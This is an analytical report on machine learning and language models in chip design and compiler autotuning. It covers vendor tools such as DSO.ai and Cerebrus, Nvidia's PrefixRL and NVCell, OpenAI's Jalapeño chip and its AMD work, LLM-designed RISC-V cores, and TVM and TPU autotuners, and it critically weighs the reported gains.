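Academics had worked on the same problem before these products appeared. The survey *Machine Learning for Electronic Design Automation* (2021) describes a recommender system by Kwon and colleagues that learns from past designs how different settings turned out, then suggests a few for a new design. The survey also covers a reinforcement learning agent from Agnesina, Chang and Lim's *VLSI Placement Parameter Optimization using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that tunes a placement tool.

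That agent's inventors compared it with both a human engineer and an older automatic tuner. On netlists it had not seen before, it produced up to 11% less wire than the engineer, but only up to 2.5% less than the tuner. It needed one placement run, while the tuner needed 50. So older automatic search seems to have been capable of most of the improvement over the engineer, and the main benefit of reinforcement learning was that it needed fewer runs.

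### What the vendors report

The most common figure in the vendors' publicity is the number of tape-outs. Synopsys (2023) announced the first 100 commercial tape-outs with DSO.ai, and Verma's slides gave a total of more than 400 a year later. Cadence (2026) reports more than 1,000, but that figure covers several AI products, including a verification platform, so it isn't a count for Cerebrus.

These numbers measure adoption. For a chip that Synopsys calls "AI-designed", the customer may have used DSO.ai on only one block and designed the rest as before. Adoption is still some evidence that the tool is useful, because chip companies are demanding customers and can return to manual tuning at any time. According to Verma, nine of the ten largest semiconductor companies use DSO.ai.

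The table shows the gains that the vendors say their customers achieved. The Cadence figures come from a press release on Business Wire and from Futurum Group's *Cadence Q4 FY 2025 Earnings Underscore AI-Led EDA Momentum*, an analyst firm's account of what Cadence's managers told investors.

| Product | Customer or chip | Reported gain | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSO.ai | STMicroelectronics, Arm core | Over 3x productivity in exploring PPA | Synopsys |
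| DSO.ai | SK hynix, one project | 15% less cell area, 5% smaller die | Synopsys |
| DSO.ai | 5 nm high-performance computing chip | 3% less power | Verma |
| DSO.ai | Xeon processor | 5% less power | Verma |
| Cerebrus | MediaTek, one block | 5% less area, over 6% less power | Business Wire |
| Cerebrus AI Studio | Samsung, 2 nm chip | 4x productivity | Futurum Group |
| Cadence AI tools | Unnamed customers | 7–12% better PPA | Futurum Group |

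Most of these figures are well below the headline claims. Synopsys advertised up to 25% lower power in 2023. According to the trade site Design & Reuse, Cadence advertised five to ten times faster chip delivery and up to 20% better power, performance and area (PPA) for Cerebrus AI Studio, a newer version in which agents manage the work. "Up to" figures describe the best case, so the lower results don't contradict them, but something nearer 5% than 25% is a better starting point for a forecast.

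The SK hynix result also shows that a gain in one part of a chip can be smaller for the chip as a whole. The cells shrank by 15%, but the die shrank by only 5%. If the smaller cells account for the whole reduction in die size, they must have filled about a third of the die. The die-size figure matters more for manufacturing, and SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, equates a 5% improvement in area with 5% more chips per wafer.

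Labour figures are harder to interpret. Andersen's slides compare more than 100 engineer-months of manual exploration with a "few days" of automatic search, but the first figure is people's labour and the second is a computer's running time. Verma's slides claim a tenfold productivity gain over manual exploration. STMicroelectronics, which used the product on a chip, reported a gain of a little over threefold, but only for exploring power, performance and area (PPA), so the rest of the project may have gone no faster.

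### Why almost nobody has tested these tools independently

Every figure in the table comes from a vendor or from a customer quoted in a vendor's publicity. No customer or academic appears to have published a controlled comparison of DSO.ai or Cerebrus with a good alternative.

Andersen's slides compare DSO.ai with experts working by hand. The task was to minimize leakage, the power that transistors waste even when they aren't switching, without making the timing worse. DSO.ai's solution had 30% less leakage than the experts' best result. That result is a sensible baseline, but the slides don't identify the chip or give the number of runs on each side. Leakage is also only part of a chip's power. If it made up a fifth of the total, the saving would be 6%, in line with the customers' figures.

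The comparison lacks a search without learning. DSO.ai can launch far more runs than an engineer has time to set up, and some of its advantage must come from that alone. A fair test would use one design and one set of tools, and give the same number of runs to DSO.ai, an older automatic tuner and a program that picks settings at random. It would also have to repeat the comparison several times, because a single search can do well by chance.

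The tools' licences ban public comparisons, which discourages anyone from publishing such a test. Goldie and colleagues mentioned this ban in defending AlphaChip. Exceptions are possible, since the UC San Diego team published results for Cadence's macro placer, but that team tested the placer itself and not Cerebrus.

An outsider with permission would still need realistic designs and manufacturing processes to test on. Production RTL is a trade secret, and foundries share the details of their newest processes only under confidentiality agreements. Academics can use open designs and older or imaginary processes, but a vendor can then object, as Google did, that the results don't apply to modern chips. The test would also be expensive, because every trial requires a full run of licensed software.

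The customers could make these comparisons more easily because they have the designs and the licences, and some have surely done so internally before paying for the product. They have little reason to publish the results, though, since reporting a gain would help their competitors and reporting none would embarrass a supplier they depend on.

### Nvidia's adders and standard cells

Nvidia's published research is more informative because the papers state their baselines. It also applies learning to the circuits themselves, which DSO.ai leaves to conventional software.

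PrefixRL designs adders, the circuits that add binary numbers. The simplest adder works from right to left, as people do on paper, and needs the carry from each digit before it can finish the next, which is slow for 64 digits. A prefix adder works out carries for groups of digits in parallel and then combines them. There are a huge number of ways to arrange the groups, and faster arrangements generally take up more area.

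Roy, Raiman and colleagues described the method in *PrefixRL* (2021). The agent starts with a working adder, represented as a grid, and adds or removes one combining step at a time. Another program makes any further changes needed to keep the adder correct. A synthesis tool then turns the design into gates and measures its area and delay, and the agent's reward depends on how much these improved. Using these measurements makes the reward much closer to what engineers want than AlphaChip's.

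The baselines included standard textbook adders and adders found by earlier search methods. At the same delay, PrefixRL's circuits were up to 16% smaller for 32-bit adders and up to 30% smaller for 64-bit ones. *Designing Arithmetic Circuits with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by the same team, reports that training for the 64-bit case took more than 32,000 GPU-hours. That is a lot of computation for an adder, but the company only has to do it once and can reuse the circuit as often as it likes.

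These circuits shipped in Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, which contain nearly 13,000 instances of AI-designed circuits, according to the 2022 article. A Hopper chip has 80 billion transistors. Even if each circuit had 10,000 transistors, which would be generous for a 64-bit adder, together they would account for 0.16% of the total. If each is 25% smaller than the circuit it replaced, like Nvidia's 64-bit adder, the whole chip is about 0.05% smaller. This estimate ignores any benefit from higher speed and could be too low if some of the circuits are much bigger than adders, but the saving would have to be 20 times larger to reach 1%.

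NVCell (Ren and Fojtik, 2021) works one level lower, on standard cells. Each cell contains a handful of transistors and the wires between them, and a company needs a new library of cells whenever it moves to a new manufacturing process. The system first arranges the transistors, for which it can use simulated annealing, and then a genetic algorithm tries different routes for the wires. These routes often break the foundry's rules, such as those on the spacing between pieces of metal. A reinforcement learning agent repairs the violations by adding small pieces of metal, and is rewarded for reducing the number of violations.

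NVCell's layouts matched or beat the area of those in an existing industrial cell library for over 90% of single-row cells. The figure excludes taller cells, which are harder, and engineers would still have to handle the failures. It is also difficult to say how much of the success is due to machine learning, since NVCell uses annealing and genetic algorithms, which are older search techniques.

It is less clear whether NVCell's output has shipped. Nvidia's claim that it saves 80 engineer-months suggests that the company uses it in production, but Nvidia didn't name a GPU or give a cell count with the claim. The claim is more believable than most productivity claims because it refers to a specific job with a known staff. The saving is still small compared with the labour of designing a whole chip. If a GPU took 1,000 engineers two years, 80 engineer-months would be about 0.3% of the total.

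### Language-model agents and GPT-Synopsys

Both EDA vendors now sell agents based on language models. Many of the published results concern verification, which checks that RTL does what the specification requires. Tenstorrent, which designs AI processors, tried Cadence's ChipStack agent for three months on three important blocks and reported that verification took as little as a quarter of the time. Altera reported a roughly tenfold reduction "in some areas". In a demonstration with Nvidia, ChipStack cut a five-week validation cycle to less than a day, according to Futurum Group's *Cadence Q2 FY 2026 Earnings Climb on Agentic AI and Record Backlog*.

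Synopsys's figures vary even more. Design & Reuse's *Synopsys Advances Agentic AI Chip Design with AMD and Microsoft* (July 2026) reports that one agent workflow shortened debugging cycles by 25% to 40% in early evaluations. For a companion workflow that tunes the physical layout, Synopsys said only that results had improved. Two months later, the company claimed up to 50 times faster verification closure and 30% higher productivity, according to Design & Reuse's *Synopsys Powers Autonomous Engineering with a Broad Portfolio of Long-Horizon Agents*. The two numbers may come from different customers, but they could also describe a single project, since making a task 50 times faster raises overall productivity by 30% if the task previously took about 24% of the engineers' time.

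These agents run on general models that have learned little about any particular design tool. On September 30, 2026, Synopsys (2026) and OpenAI announced GPT-Synopsys, a model meant to fix this. OpenAI licenses Synopsys's software to develop the model, and the two companies will sell it together and share the revenue under a multi-year agreement (Design & Reuse, *OpenAI and Synopsys Announce GPT-Synopsys*).

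An engineer would give GPT-Synopsys an objective, such as lower power or a design that meets its timing limits. The model would run the Synopsys tools, interpret their reports, change the design and try again until it had a verified result for the engineer to review. DSO.ai has a narrower job, mostly choosing good settings for a design that somebody else has written. Design tools should also be useful for training a language model, because they return a measured area or a list of timing failures for every attempt. Neither company has explained in detail how the training works.

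So far they have shown very little. The announcement contains no benchmark, no comparison with a general model using the same tools, and no release date, though it says "early technology engagements" with leading semiconductor customers are under way. OpenAI's work on Jalapeño and with AMD gives some reason to expect a specialized model would be useful, but GPT-Synopsys will have to work for engineers who didn't build it, on designs its developers have never seen.

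Confidentiality could also limit the model. The companies promise not to train it on customers' data. Customers will insist on this, but it keeps the most realistic designs out of the training data. The model will also run on OpenAI's infrastructure, and a company that competes with Jalapeño might hesitate to send its unreleased designs there, even if the contract guarantees encryption.

### Saved labour or better chips

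The evidence that AI design tools save labour is stronger than the evidence that they produce better chips. Several customers independently report savings, and at least some of them are probably right, because the software sets up and compares runs overnight, work that engineers used to do by hand. In a press release about an industry award, Synopsys (2026) quotes an AMD executive who credits its AI tools with shorter design times but gives no figure.

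How much labour these tools save across a whole project is much less certain. If exploring PPA takes a fifth of a project's engineering time, tripling productivity in that work saves 13% of the total. Cadence plans to charge extra for its agents and expects them to increase use of its other tools, so some of the money customers save on engineers will go to licences and computing.

The customer reports are also reasonable evidence of slightly better chips, with savings of around 3% to 6% in power and 5% in area. Much of this may not require machine learning, since the older tuner came close in the academic test. Some of the labour savings and quality gains may also be alternatives, because a team can either stop the search once it matches what the engineers would have achieved, saving their time, or let it continue in the hope of a better layout. In that case, adding the largest labour saving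 to the largest PPA gain would count the same search twice.

Making an accelerator 5% smaller would probably increase the supply of AI computation more than saving several months of engineers' time, because every wafer would yield more chips. But none of the customer results in the table is for a named AI accelerator, and the AI-designed circuits that Nvidia has shipped in an accelerator probably changed that chip's size by far less than 1%.

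## Language models in the design of OpenAI's Jalapeño chip and AMD's processors

OpenAI used its language models to rewrite parts of the Jalapeño chip's vector and matrix units, the circuits that do most of an accelerator's computation. The company estimates that this shrank the logic in the vector units by about 13% and in the matrix units by about 10%. It has since applied the same approach to AMD's processors. These were general models, unlike PrefixRL, which Nvidia built only to design arithmetic circuits.

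### How a language model improves a circuit

The process starts with working RTL for one block, such as a floating-point multiplier. The model writes a version that should do the same job with fewer gates, less power or a shorter delay. It then uses Synopsys's design tools to check that the behaviour hasn't changed and to estimate the new version's power, performance and area. The best version so far becomes the starting point for further attempts.

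The behaviour check makes it safe to let a language model rewrite a chip's circuits. Two 32-bit inputs have about 18 billion billion combinations, too many to test one by one, so equivalence-checking software treats the original and rewritten circuits as logical formulas and tries to prove that no input makes their outputs differ. A wrong circuit fails the check and wastes only some computing time. Rewrites that change the timing are harder to handle. If a multiplication used to take two clock cycles and now takes one, the two versions produce their outputs at different times, and the circuits that use the result may need changes too.

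The PPA estimate comes from synthesis, which is much quicker than a full layout, so the model can make many attempts. But synthesis happens before placement and routing, so the estimate can miss wiring problems. PrefixRL learned from the same kind of estimate but could change only the steps of an adder. A language model can change anything engineers can express in code, including how a block stores its data.

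### Jalapeño's arithmetic units

In November 2026, OpenAI published an account of how it used language models to help design its Jalapeño chip. The details here come from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI开始优化芯片“大脑”* (2026). OpenAI began using GPT-4o, released in 2024, on the design in early 2025. In the vector unit, which applies one operation to many numbers at once, the models changed the adders, the multipliers, the circuits that convert between number formats, and the way the unit divides its work into clock cycles. In the matrix unit, they redesigned the floating-point arithmetic and the circuits for low-precision dot products.

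One rewritten multiplier takes up about 15% less area after synthesis and finishes in one clock cycle instead of two. An adder also shrank by about 15% but still takes two cycles. The multiplier result is more surprising because the whole multiplication now has to fit into a single cycle, and faster logic usually needs more gates. Removing the registers that held the half-finished result does save area, but if the clock speed stayed the same, the original multiplier must also have had a fair amount of room for improvement.

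Shan and colleagues report OpenAI's claim that the AI-assisted blocks also had better timing and power than the "initial blocks", so the team didn't get smaller circuits by accepting slower ones. But the size of the improvement depends partly on how good the initial blocks were, and they came from a new team designing its first chip in a hurry. Brockman said that people had already optimized some of the components, but a block that engineers had refined over several product generations would be harder to improve.

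The estimate for the vector unit has also changed. In August, OpenAI gave reductions of 8% for the vector unit and 10% for the matrix unit. The difference may be because the August figures covered each unit's whole area, including memories that the models didn't shrink, while the November figures cover only standard cells. The two sets of figures agree if standard cells fill about 60% of the vector unit and nearly all of the matrix unit. OpenAI may also have counted more changes the second time.

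According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's engineers confirmed the improvements while testing the manufactured chip. Such tests can show that the new circuits work, which hasn't been shown for most AI-designed circuits. The tests can't measure the saving directly, because nobody manufactured a Jalapeño with the old circuits.

The effect on the whole chip depends on how much of the silicon these units fill. If, as a hypothetical example, the matrix units originally took up 30% of the compute die and the vector units 10%, all of it standard cells, the changes would free about 4% of the die. Jalapeño's compute die is about as large as manufacturing equipment can print in one piece, so the team probably wanted room for more circuits rather than a smaller die. OpenAI says the optimized arithmetic let the team fit more compute performance into the chip on schedule. Making matrix units 10% smaller leaves room for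 11% more of them in the same space, and making vector units 13% smaller leaves room for 15% more.

Even if the chip could do 11% more arithmetic, it would produce less than 11% more answers for users. A language model first reads the prompt, then writes its answer token by token. Arithmetic limits the speed of reading, but during writing the chip mostly waits for data from memory. Extra arithmetic units also need power, which Shan and colleagues consider a tighter limit on OpenAI's datacenters than money or floor space.

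### Work per watt

OpenAI says Jalapeño does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's chips. It announced this figure together with its account of how AI helped design the chip, but the figure doesn't measure AI's contribution. That would require comparing Jalapeño with a version designed without AI, and OpenAI's figure compares it with Nvidia's products.

The test was InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's public benchmark for serving language models. On GPT-OSS 120B, Jalapeño's peak throughput per watt was 1.9 times that of Nvidia's GB200. Compared with the newer GB300, it was 1.7 times as high on DeepSeek R1 and 1.5 times as high on Kimi K2.5. OpenAI divided each chip's throughput by its rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300. Jalapeño never drew more than 550 watts for long in these tests, so its advantage per watt actually used could be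 larger, unless the Nvidia chips also ran well below their ratings.

Shan and colleagues watched the InferenceX runs in OpenAI's lab, but OpenAI supplied all the numbers. They call the comparison with the GB200 and GB300 "somewhat incomplete and unfair", because Jalapeño uses a newer kind of memory, HBM4, and will compete with Nvidia's Rubin chips, which use it too. Jalapeño also produced more tokens per megawatt than the best public Rubin results, from July 2026, and roughly the same number per dollar. The Rubin results used speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens for the large one to check, while Jalapeño ran without it. The chip therefore seems to be very good, at least on the fairly short, simple requests in the benchmark.

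OpenAI credits these results to designing the chip, memory, network, software and racks together. The AI-optimized circuits can explain only a small part of the advantage. Even if the whole chip saved as large a share of its area as the vector unit did, and all of that saving became extra work per watt, the gain would be about 15%. Without that gain, Jalapeño would still do 1.3 to 1.65 times as much work per watt as the Nvidia chips. The circuits' true contribution is probably much smaller than 15%, for the reasons above.

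This calculation leaves out AI's other contributions. The models helped the team explore different implementations of the chip, and AI-written kernels account for some of its speed in the benchmark. The calculation also excludes the revised version of Jalapeño, which was already being manufactured in August. Shan and colleagues expect the revision to do about 25% more work per watt than the tested chip, but they don't say how much of that gain came from AI.

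The advantage, whatever its source, applies only to inference. OpenAI still depends heavily on Nvidia and other suppliers for training (Axios, *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance*, 2026).

### The nine months

OpenAI's Jalapeño chip took nine months to go from initial design to tape-out, according to the body of the company's June announcement (OpenAI, 2026). The summary at the top says "from design to production in nine months", which cannot be right, because tape-out was in November 2025 and seven months later OpenAI still had engineering samples in a lab.

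"Initial design" means the first RTL, and by then a team has normally settled much of the architecture. IEEE Spectrum also counts the nine months from the first RTL, and gives less than 20 months from concept to first silicon. The dates below come mostly from Shan and colleagues. The start of the RTL is nine months before tape-out, and the arrival of the first chips is inferred from their remark that OpenAI had been testing silicon for three months by late August.

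| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI starts hiring the team |
| About February 2025 | Engineers start the RTL |
| November 2025 | Tape-out |
| About May 2026 | First chips reach the lab |
| End of 2026 | Planned start of deployment |
| 2027 | Production increases, mostly late in the year |

On this schedule, more than three years will pass between the first hire and large-scale production. The part that OpenAI says its models accelerated took nine months. If the models had cut that to six months, the foundry would still have needed the same amount of time to make the chips.

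Nine months from first RTL to tape-out is still fast. OpenAI believes it is the fastest development cycle ever for a high-performance chip of this kind, but it doesn't list other chips' development times. Roach (2026), in *‘This is how AI should be used’*, reports that OpenAI cut typical development timelines in half. That would make the typical timeline about 18 months measured from first RTL, or 32 measured from the start of hiring.

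Broadcom probably deserves a large part of the credit. OpenAI did the core design with some help from Broadcom, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026), but that help included a lot of difficult work. OpenAI lists Broadcom's part as silicon implementation, networking and connectivity, while Celestica, an electronics manufacturer, contributed the boards and racks. Silicon implementation generally means turning finished RTL into a layout that a foundry can manufacture, so much of it falls within those nine months. A new team without such an experienced partner would have had to learn how to do it first.

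Shan and colleagues see the schedule as evidence that AI speeds up chip design. They also say the schedule didn't surprise them, because OpenAI had spent a lot of money, made pragmatic design decisions and hired an exceptionally strong team. They suggest that starting from scratch may also have helped, since OpenAI didn't have to stay compatible with older chips or software. All of these factors would have shortened the project even without AI.

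Brockman told CNBC that how much the models compressed the timeline "was very surprising to us", according to All About Circuits. On OpenAI's podcast, he gave the example of optimizations that put the team perhaps a month ahead. Saving a month is much less than halving the schedule, though there may have been several such cases.

GPT-4o also couldn't manage long engineering tasks by itself, so engineers must have directed most of the early work. Current models can do far more. OpenAI says the second generation of the chip is "deep in development" and a third is taking shape, so it should soon be possible to tell from their schedules whether better models shorten projects, although reusing much of the first chip's design could also shorten work on the second.

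### AMD's graphics and CPU blocks

AMD's designs are harder to improve than a startup team's first chip. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's models rewrote the code for important, already highly optimized blocks of AMD's flagship GPU in SystemVerilog, a common language for RTL, and improved power, performance and area (PPA) by up to 14%. AMD also validated changes to blocks of its next flagship CPU, with single-digit percentage improvements.

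Neither company has published how the 14% is split between power, performance and area. If the three gains are multiplied together, a block that runs 4% faster, uses 5% less power and takes up 4% less area would score 14%, but so would a block that is 12% smaller and otherwise unchanged. The second block would save a useful amount of silicon but wouldn't make the chip faster or reduce its electricity use.

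The companies also haven't said how much of the GPU these blocks fill. If the blocks fill a tenth of the die and the whole 14% gain is in area, the die shrinks by a little over 1%. Most of the blocks improved by less, since 14% is the best result. The single-digit CPU results may be a better guide to what a typical well-optimized block can gain.

OpenAI says this work achieved progress on particular blocks in under five months that would normally take about a year. This doesn't imply that AMD's next GPU will arrive seven months early. If the claim is accurate, those blocks improved at least 2.4 times as fast as usual. The usual pace is an estimate, and the comparison doesn't show how many engineers worked on the blocks or how much computing the models used.

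The best evidence that the gains are real is that AMD put some of the changes into a design it recently sent for manufacturing, and others into its production design files for later versions. Mistakes at this stage are so costly that AMD's engineers must have been satisfied with the checks. But nobody has published measurements from finished AMD silicon, so the 14% is still a prediction by design tools. The power figure is the most likely to change, because it depends on the final wiring and on the programs customers run.

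### OpenAI's test on open processors

AMD's RTL is secret, so outsiders can't repeat that work. OpenAI also tested its models on two open-source processor cores, PicoRV32 and Ibex. Both use RISC-V, a set of processor instructions that anyone may implement, and both are tiny compared with a GPU. In one task, the model received the core's RTL and had to make the core do more work in a given time. In the other, it had to design the core from a written specification alone.

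OpenAI scored 9,881 runs across different models, tasks and token budgets. With a budget of about 112,000 tokens per run, GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average score on the optimization task for both cores. On PicoRV32 its average was about twice that of GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version, though a doubled score doesn't mean a processor twice as fast. In this test the newer general model was clearly better at chip design with the same task and budget, a comparison that the Jalapeño and AMD results don't provide.

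All five models scored higher when they designed a core from a specification than when they improved an existing one. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged normalized scores of over 0.7 on PicoRV32 and about 0.75 on Ibex. New designs may have scored higher partly because they don't inherit an existing core's structure. But OpenAI notes that the models could also leave features out of the new cores, such as performance counters and some extra instructions, so the highest-scoring cores may not be usable in a product.

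OpenAI also wants future versions of the test to limit the chip area and check timing after physical synthesis. Both omissions are serious. PicoRV32's designer chose small size over speed, so a model with no area limit can speed it up with well-known techniques. Without a proper timing check, a design can do more in each clock cycle than a real chip would have time for. Both cores have also been public for years, so the models have probably seen their code and many discussions of how to improve it.

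Other AI-designed processors have similar gaps. An AI agent from the startup Verkor designed a complete RISC-V processor, VerCore, in 12 hours. VerCore existed only in simulation when TechSpot published *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch*, and its layout used an academic model of a 7-nanometre process. Verkor planned to show a version running on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture.

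### When a short test picks the wrong design

In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation*, Itoh and Kadomoto (2026) of the University of Tokyo had language models develop a very simple RISC-V core into one that can start three instructions at once and execute them out of order. They put the designs on an FPGA and found that a short simulation can mislead an agent. GPT models or Claude Opus 5.5 coordinated the work in the multi-agent runs, and a smaller Qwen model did most of the implementation. A human set the goals, suggested the main directions and decided when to stop.

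The finished core scores 5.61 per megahertz on CoreMark, a standard processor benchmark. That is four times the starting core's score and 12% above the published result for NaxRiscv, a human-designed open core. But the new core runs at 130 megahertz and NaxRiscv at 155, so NaxRiscv completes about 6% more work per second, and it uses fewer than half as many logic elements. NaxRiscv's figures come from a faster grade of FPGA, which accounts for some of its higher clock speed, and the two cores also differ in memory and compiler settings. The agents' core is competitive with NaxRiscv, but it isn't clear that it is better.

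Partway through the project, the agents added a better branch predictor, the part of a processor that guesses which instructions will come next. In a misleading test that repeated CoreMark ten times, the modified core needed fewer clock cycles than its predecessor, but over 8,000 repetitions on the FPGA, it needed 9.98% more.

A detailed simulation showed that the new core was about 2.6% more efficient through the 237th repetition, but suddenly slowed down at the 238th and did not recover. Even a test 20 times longer than the original would have favoured the wrong design.

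The cause was a different predictor, which decides whether an instruction that loads data from memory should wait for earlier instructions that write to memory. If a load runs too early, the processor has to repeat it. After one such repeat, the predictor made the load wait for the earlier writes every time. The load never ran too early again, so the predictor never received the feedback that would have changed its prediction. The waiting load also occupied a slot that other memory operations needed. The agents traced the fault themselves and tried clearing the predictor's entry after a repeat, which removed the sudden slowdown in a 400-repetition simulation.

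A check for correct behaviour could not have caught this, because a slow processor can still give the right answers. Longer tests can, but a full simulation of 8,000 repetitions took almost four hours. The FPGA took about 25 minutes, including the time to prepare the design. In the records for three changes that ended up in the final core, the agents simulated 27 candidates but ran only two on the FPGA board, so they still selected candidates mostly by short simulations.

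This was one fault in one small core, and companies such as AMD test much more thoroughly. It also has little bearing on Jalapeño's smaller arithmetic circuits, because their area is the same however long the chip runs and an adder's behavior doesn't depend on earlier inputs. The danger is greater in blocks with predictors, queues and schedulers, where speed depends on what happened thousands of cycles earlier. OpenAI's models also changed control logic, and any part of AMD's 14% that comes from higher performance in such blocks will need long tests on real workloads.

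## Compiler autotuning with learned cost models

Compiler engineers can test ideas much faster than chip designers. A candidate program compiles and runs on the real chip in a few seconds, so an autotuner can time thousands of versions. Learned cost models mainly reduce the number of versions it has to time. Research systems of this kind have reported speedups of up to 3.8 times, while Google's tuner sped up the company's own models by an average of 5%. The gap is partly because 3.8 times is a best case, but Google also had a much stronger baseline.

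### One multiplication, many programs

Multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices, A and B, takes 64 multiplications however the compiler arranges the work, because each of the 16 numbers in the result, C, is the sum of four products. But the arrangement affects how much data the chip has to move. An accelerator keeps most of its data in a large, slow memory and can fit only a little in the fast memory beside its arithmetic units. Waiting for the slow memory often takes longer than the arithmetic.

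The simplest program computes one number of C at a time. Each requires loading four numbers from A and four from B, for 128 loads in all, although A and B together contain only 32 numbers. A program can avoid many repeated loads by computing a rectangular piece of C, called a tile, all at once. With a 2-by-2 tile, every number it loads contributes to two results. The table assumes that fast memory holds the tile's running totals and the inputs for the current step.

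| Tile | Numbers held in fast memory | Loads from slow memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 by 1 | 3 | 128 |
| 2 by 2 | 8 | 64 |
| 2 by 4 | 14 | 48 |
| 4 by 4 | 24 | 32 |

On a chip whose fast memory holds 16 numbers, the 2-by-4 tile is the best of these. If the memory holds 24, the 4-by-4 tile needs the fewest loads. But if the chip has four cores, 2-by-2 tiles may still be faster, because each core can work on its own tile, while a single 4-by-4 tile leaves three cores idle.

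The order of the loops matters too, because memory usually delivers several neighbouring numbers at once. If the program stores B row by row, a loop that runs along a row uses all of them, while a loop that runs down a column may use only one from each delivery.

Fusion saves further transfers. Suppose the model's next step replaces every negative number in C with zero. A separate kernel would have to read C from slow memory and write the result back, which takes 32 transfers. A fused kernel avoids these by replacing the negative numbers before it writes C to slow memory. In total, the simplest program moves 176 numbers, and a fused program with 2-by-4 tiles moves 64.

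Real matrices have thousands of rows, and real chips have several levels of memory. *Learning to Optimize Tensor Programs* (Chen, Zheng et al., 2018) estimated that a single GPU operation can have billions of possible implementations.

### The tuning loop

Their system, AutoTVM, belongs to the open-source compiler TVM. It repeats four steps:

1. Simulated annealing looks for versions of the program that the cost model predicts will be fast.
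2. The tuner picks a batch of 64 or so, mostly from the best predictions but with a few random choices in case the model is wrong.
3. It compiles these versions and times them on the chip.
4. It retrains the cost model on all the measurements so far.

When time runs out, the tuner keeps the fastest version it has measured. A bad prediction can therefore waste time or cause the tuner to miss a good version, but it can't make a slow version look fast.

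The model doesn't have to predict exact running times, because the tuner only needs to know which versions are faster. Chen and colleagues therefore trained it to put pairs of programs in the right order, by minimizing the sum over all pairs of

log(1 + exp(−sign(*cᵢ* − *cⱼ*) × (*f*(*xᵢ*) − *f*(*xⱼ*))))

Here *cᵢ* is the measured time of program *xᵢ*, and *f*(*xᵢ*) is the model's predicted cost. If program *i* is slower than program *j* and the model gives it a much higher cost, the penalty is close to zero. If the model ranks them in the wrong order, the penalty grows with the size of the mistake.

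Whether a cost model is trained to rank options by speed or to predict their run times can make a large difference. In *A Learned Performance Model for Tensor Processing Units*, Kaufman, Phothilimthana and colleagues (2020) trained models both ways to choose tile sizes on Google's TPUs. Compared with the best known tile sizes, kernels took 6.8% longer on average with the sizes chosen by the ranking model and 17.7% longer with those chosen by the model that predicted times.

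### AutoTVM and Ansor

AutoTVM's developers compared their learned search with a random search that used no learning, a comparison that is missing for DSO.ai. They tested both on convolutions, the main operation in many image models, using an Nvidia GPU. The versions AutoTVM found were twice as fast as those from random search. A cost model that had already seen similar operations made the search itself two to ten times faster.

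Complete models tuned with AutoTVM ran 1.2 to 3.8 times as fast as they did in existing frameworks, depending on the model and the chip. On single operations, Chen and colleagues describe AutoTVM only as competitive with vendor libraries, which are hand-tuned kernels that companies such as Nvidia supply for their own chips. Some of the whole-model gain came from fusing several operations into one kernel, which a library can't do for every combination because its list of kernels is fixed.

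AutoTVM still needed a lot of human work because it could only fill in the blanks in templates written by engineers, and TVM contained more than 15,000 lines of them. *Ansor* (Zheng, Jia et al., 2020) replaced the templates with six general rules that generate program outlines for any given computation. It fills in details such as tile sizes at random, then improves the programs by mutating and recombining them. The cost model can score thousands of candidates in seconds, and only the most promising ones run on the chip.

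Ansor's programs ran up to 3.8 times as fast as the best alternative for each model on an Intel CPU, 2.6 times as fast on an ARM CPU and 1.7 times as fast on an Nvidia GPU. The gain was large for DCGAN, an image generator that relies on an operation with many multiplications by zero. Ansor found an arrangement that let the compiler remove them. Ansor's advantage over vendor libraries was greatest for unusual matrix shapes and small batches, which are hard to optimize by hand.

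These tests covered five standard models, and Zheng and colleagues give no average for the programs that companies run. The tests all used 32-bit numbers, but most AI computation now uses lower precision and specialized matrix units, for which vendors have written very fast kernels.

Much of Ansor's success came from having more programs to choose from. A tuner can't find a program that its rules never generate, however good its cost model is. Limiting Ansor to roughly the programs that the old templates could express hurt the final result more than removing any other part of the system.

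### Google's TPU autotuners

Google's baseline was harder to beat because experts had been improving its XLA compiler for TPUs since 2016. XLA chose tile sizes with a hand-tuned formula. Kaufman and colleagues trained a neural network on about 100 production and research programs to choose them instead. The network's choices were on average 3.7% slower than the best known ones, compared with 6.1% for the formula's. But on programs chosen to be unlike the training data, the formula did better, with choices 2.3% slower than the best known, compared with 6.3% for the network's.

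The network and XLA's own formula were even closer inside a tuner. When each picked ten tile sizes per kernel to test on a TPU, the resulting programs were within 1% to 3% of each other in speed. The network was more useful for fusion, where XLA had no precise formula. Given ten minutes of TPU time, the tuner found programs that were 1.5% faster on average with the network than without it. One minute of TPU time with the network gave results as good as ten minutes without it.

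Phothilimthana, Sabne and colleagues built XTAT, which tunes fusion, tile sizes, memory layout and compiler flags (*A Flexible Approach to Autotuning Multi-Pass Machine Learning Compilers*, 2021). They tested it on 150 models from Google's production and research work. The average speedup was 5%, and 107 of the models gained less than that.

The largest speedup, 2.4 times, was for a speech model. XLA had fused a convolution with an operation that forced the convolution to use small tiles. XTAT separated the two, which allowed a tile 12.5 times larger. This model contributes 0.5 to 1 percentage point of the 5% average, depending on how the researchers calculated that average.

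Machine learning saved Google testing time but did little to improve the result. On models it wasn't trained on, the learned cost model led to almost the same speedups as testing everything on hardware, and it cut the TPU time for tuning fusion and layout by a factor of 240. Simulated annealing and evolutionary search reliably beat reinforcement learning on fusion, so most of the 5% came from ordinary search.

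#### Why a strong baseline leaves so little

A tuner can only recover time that the existing program wastes. If a kernel already runs at 80% of the hardware's maximum speed, a perfect version would be only 1.25 times as fast. Vendors and compiler teams put most of their effort into the operations customers use most, so those kernels have the least room for improvement.

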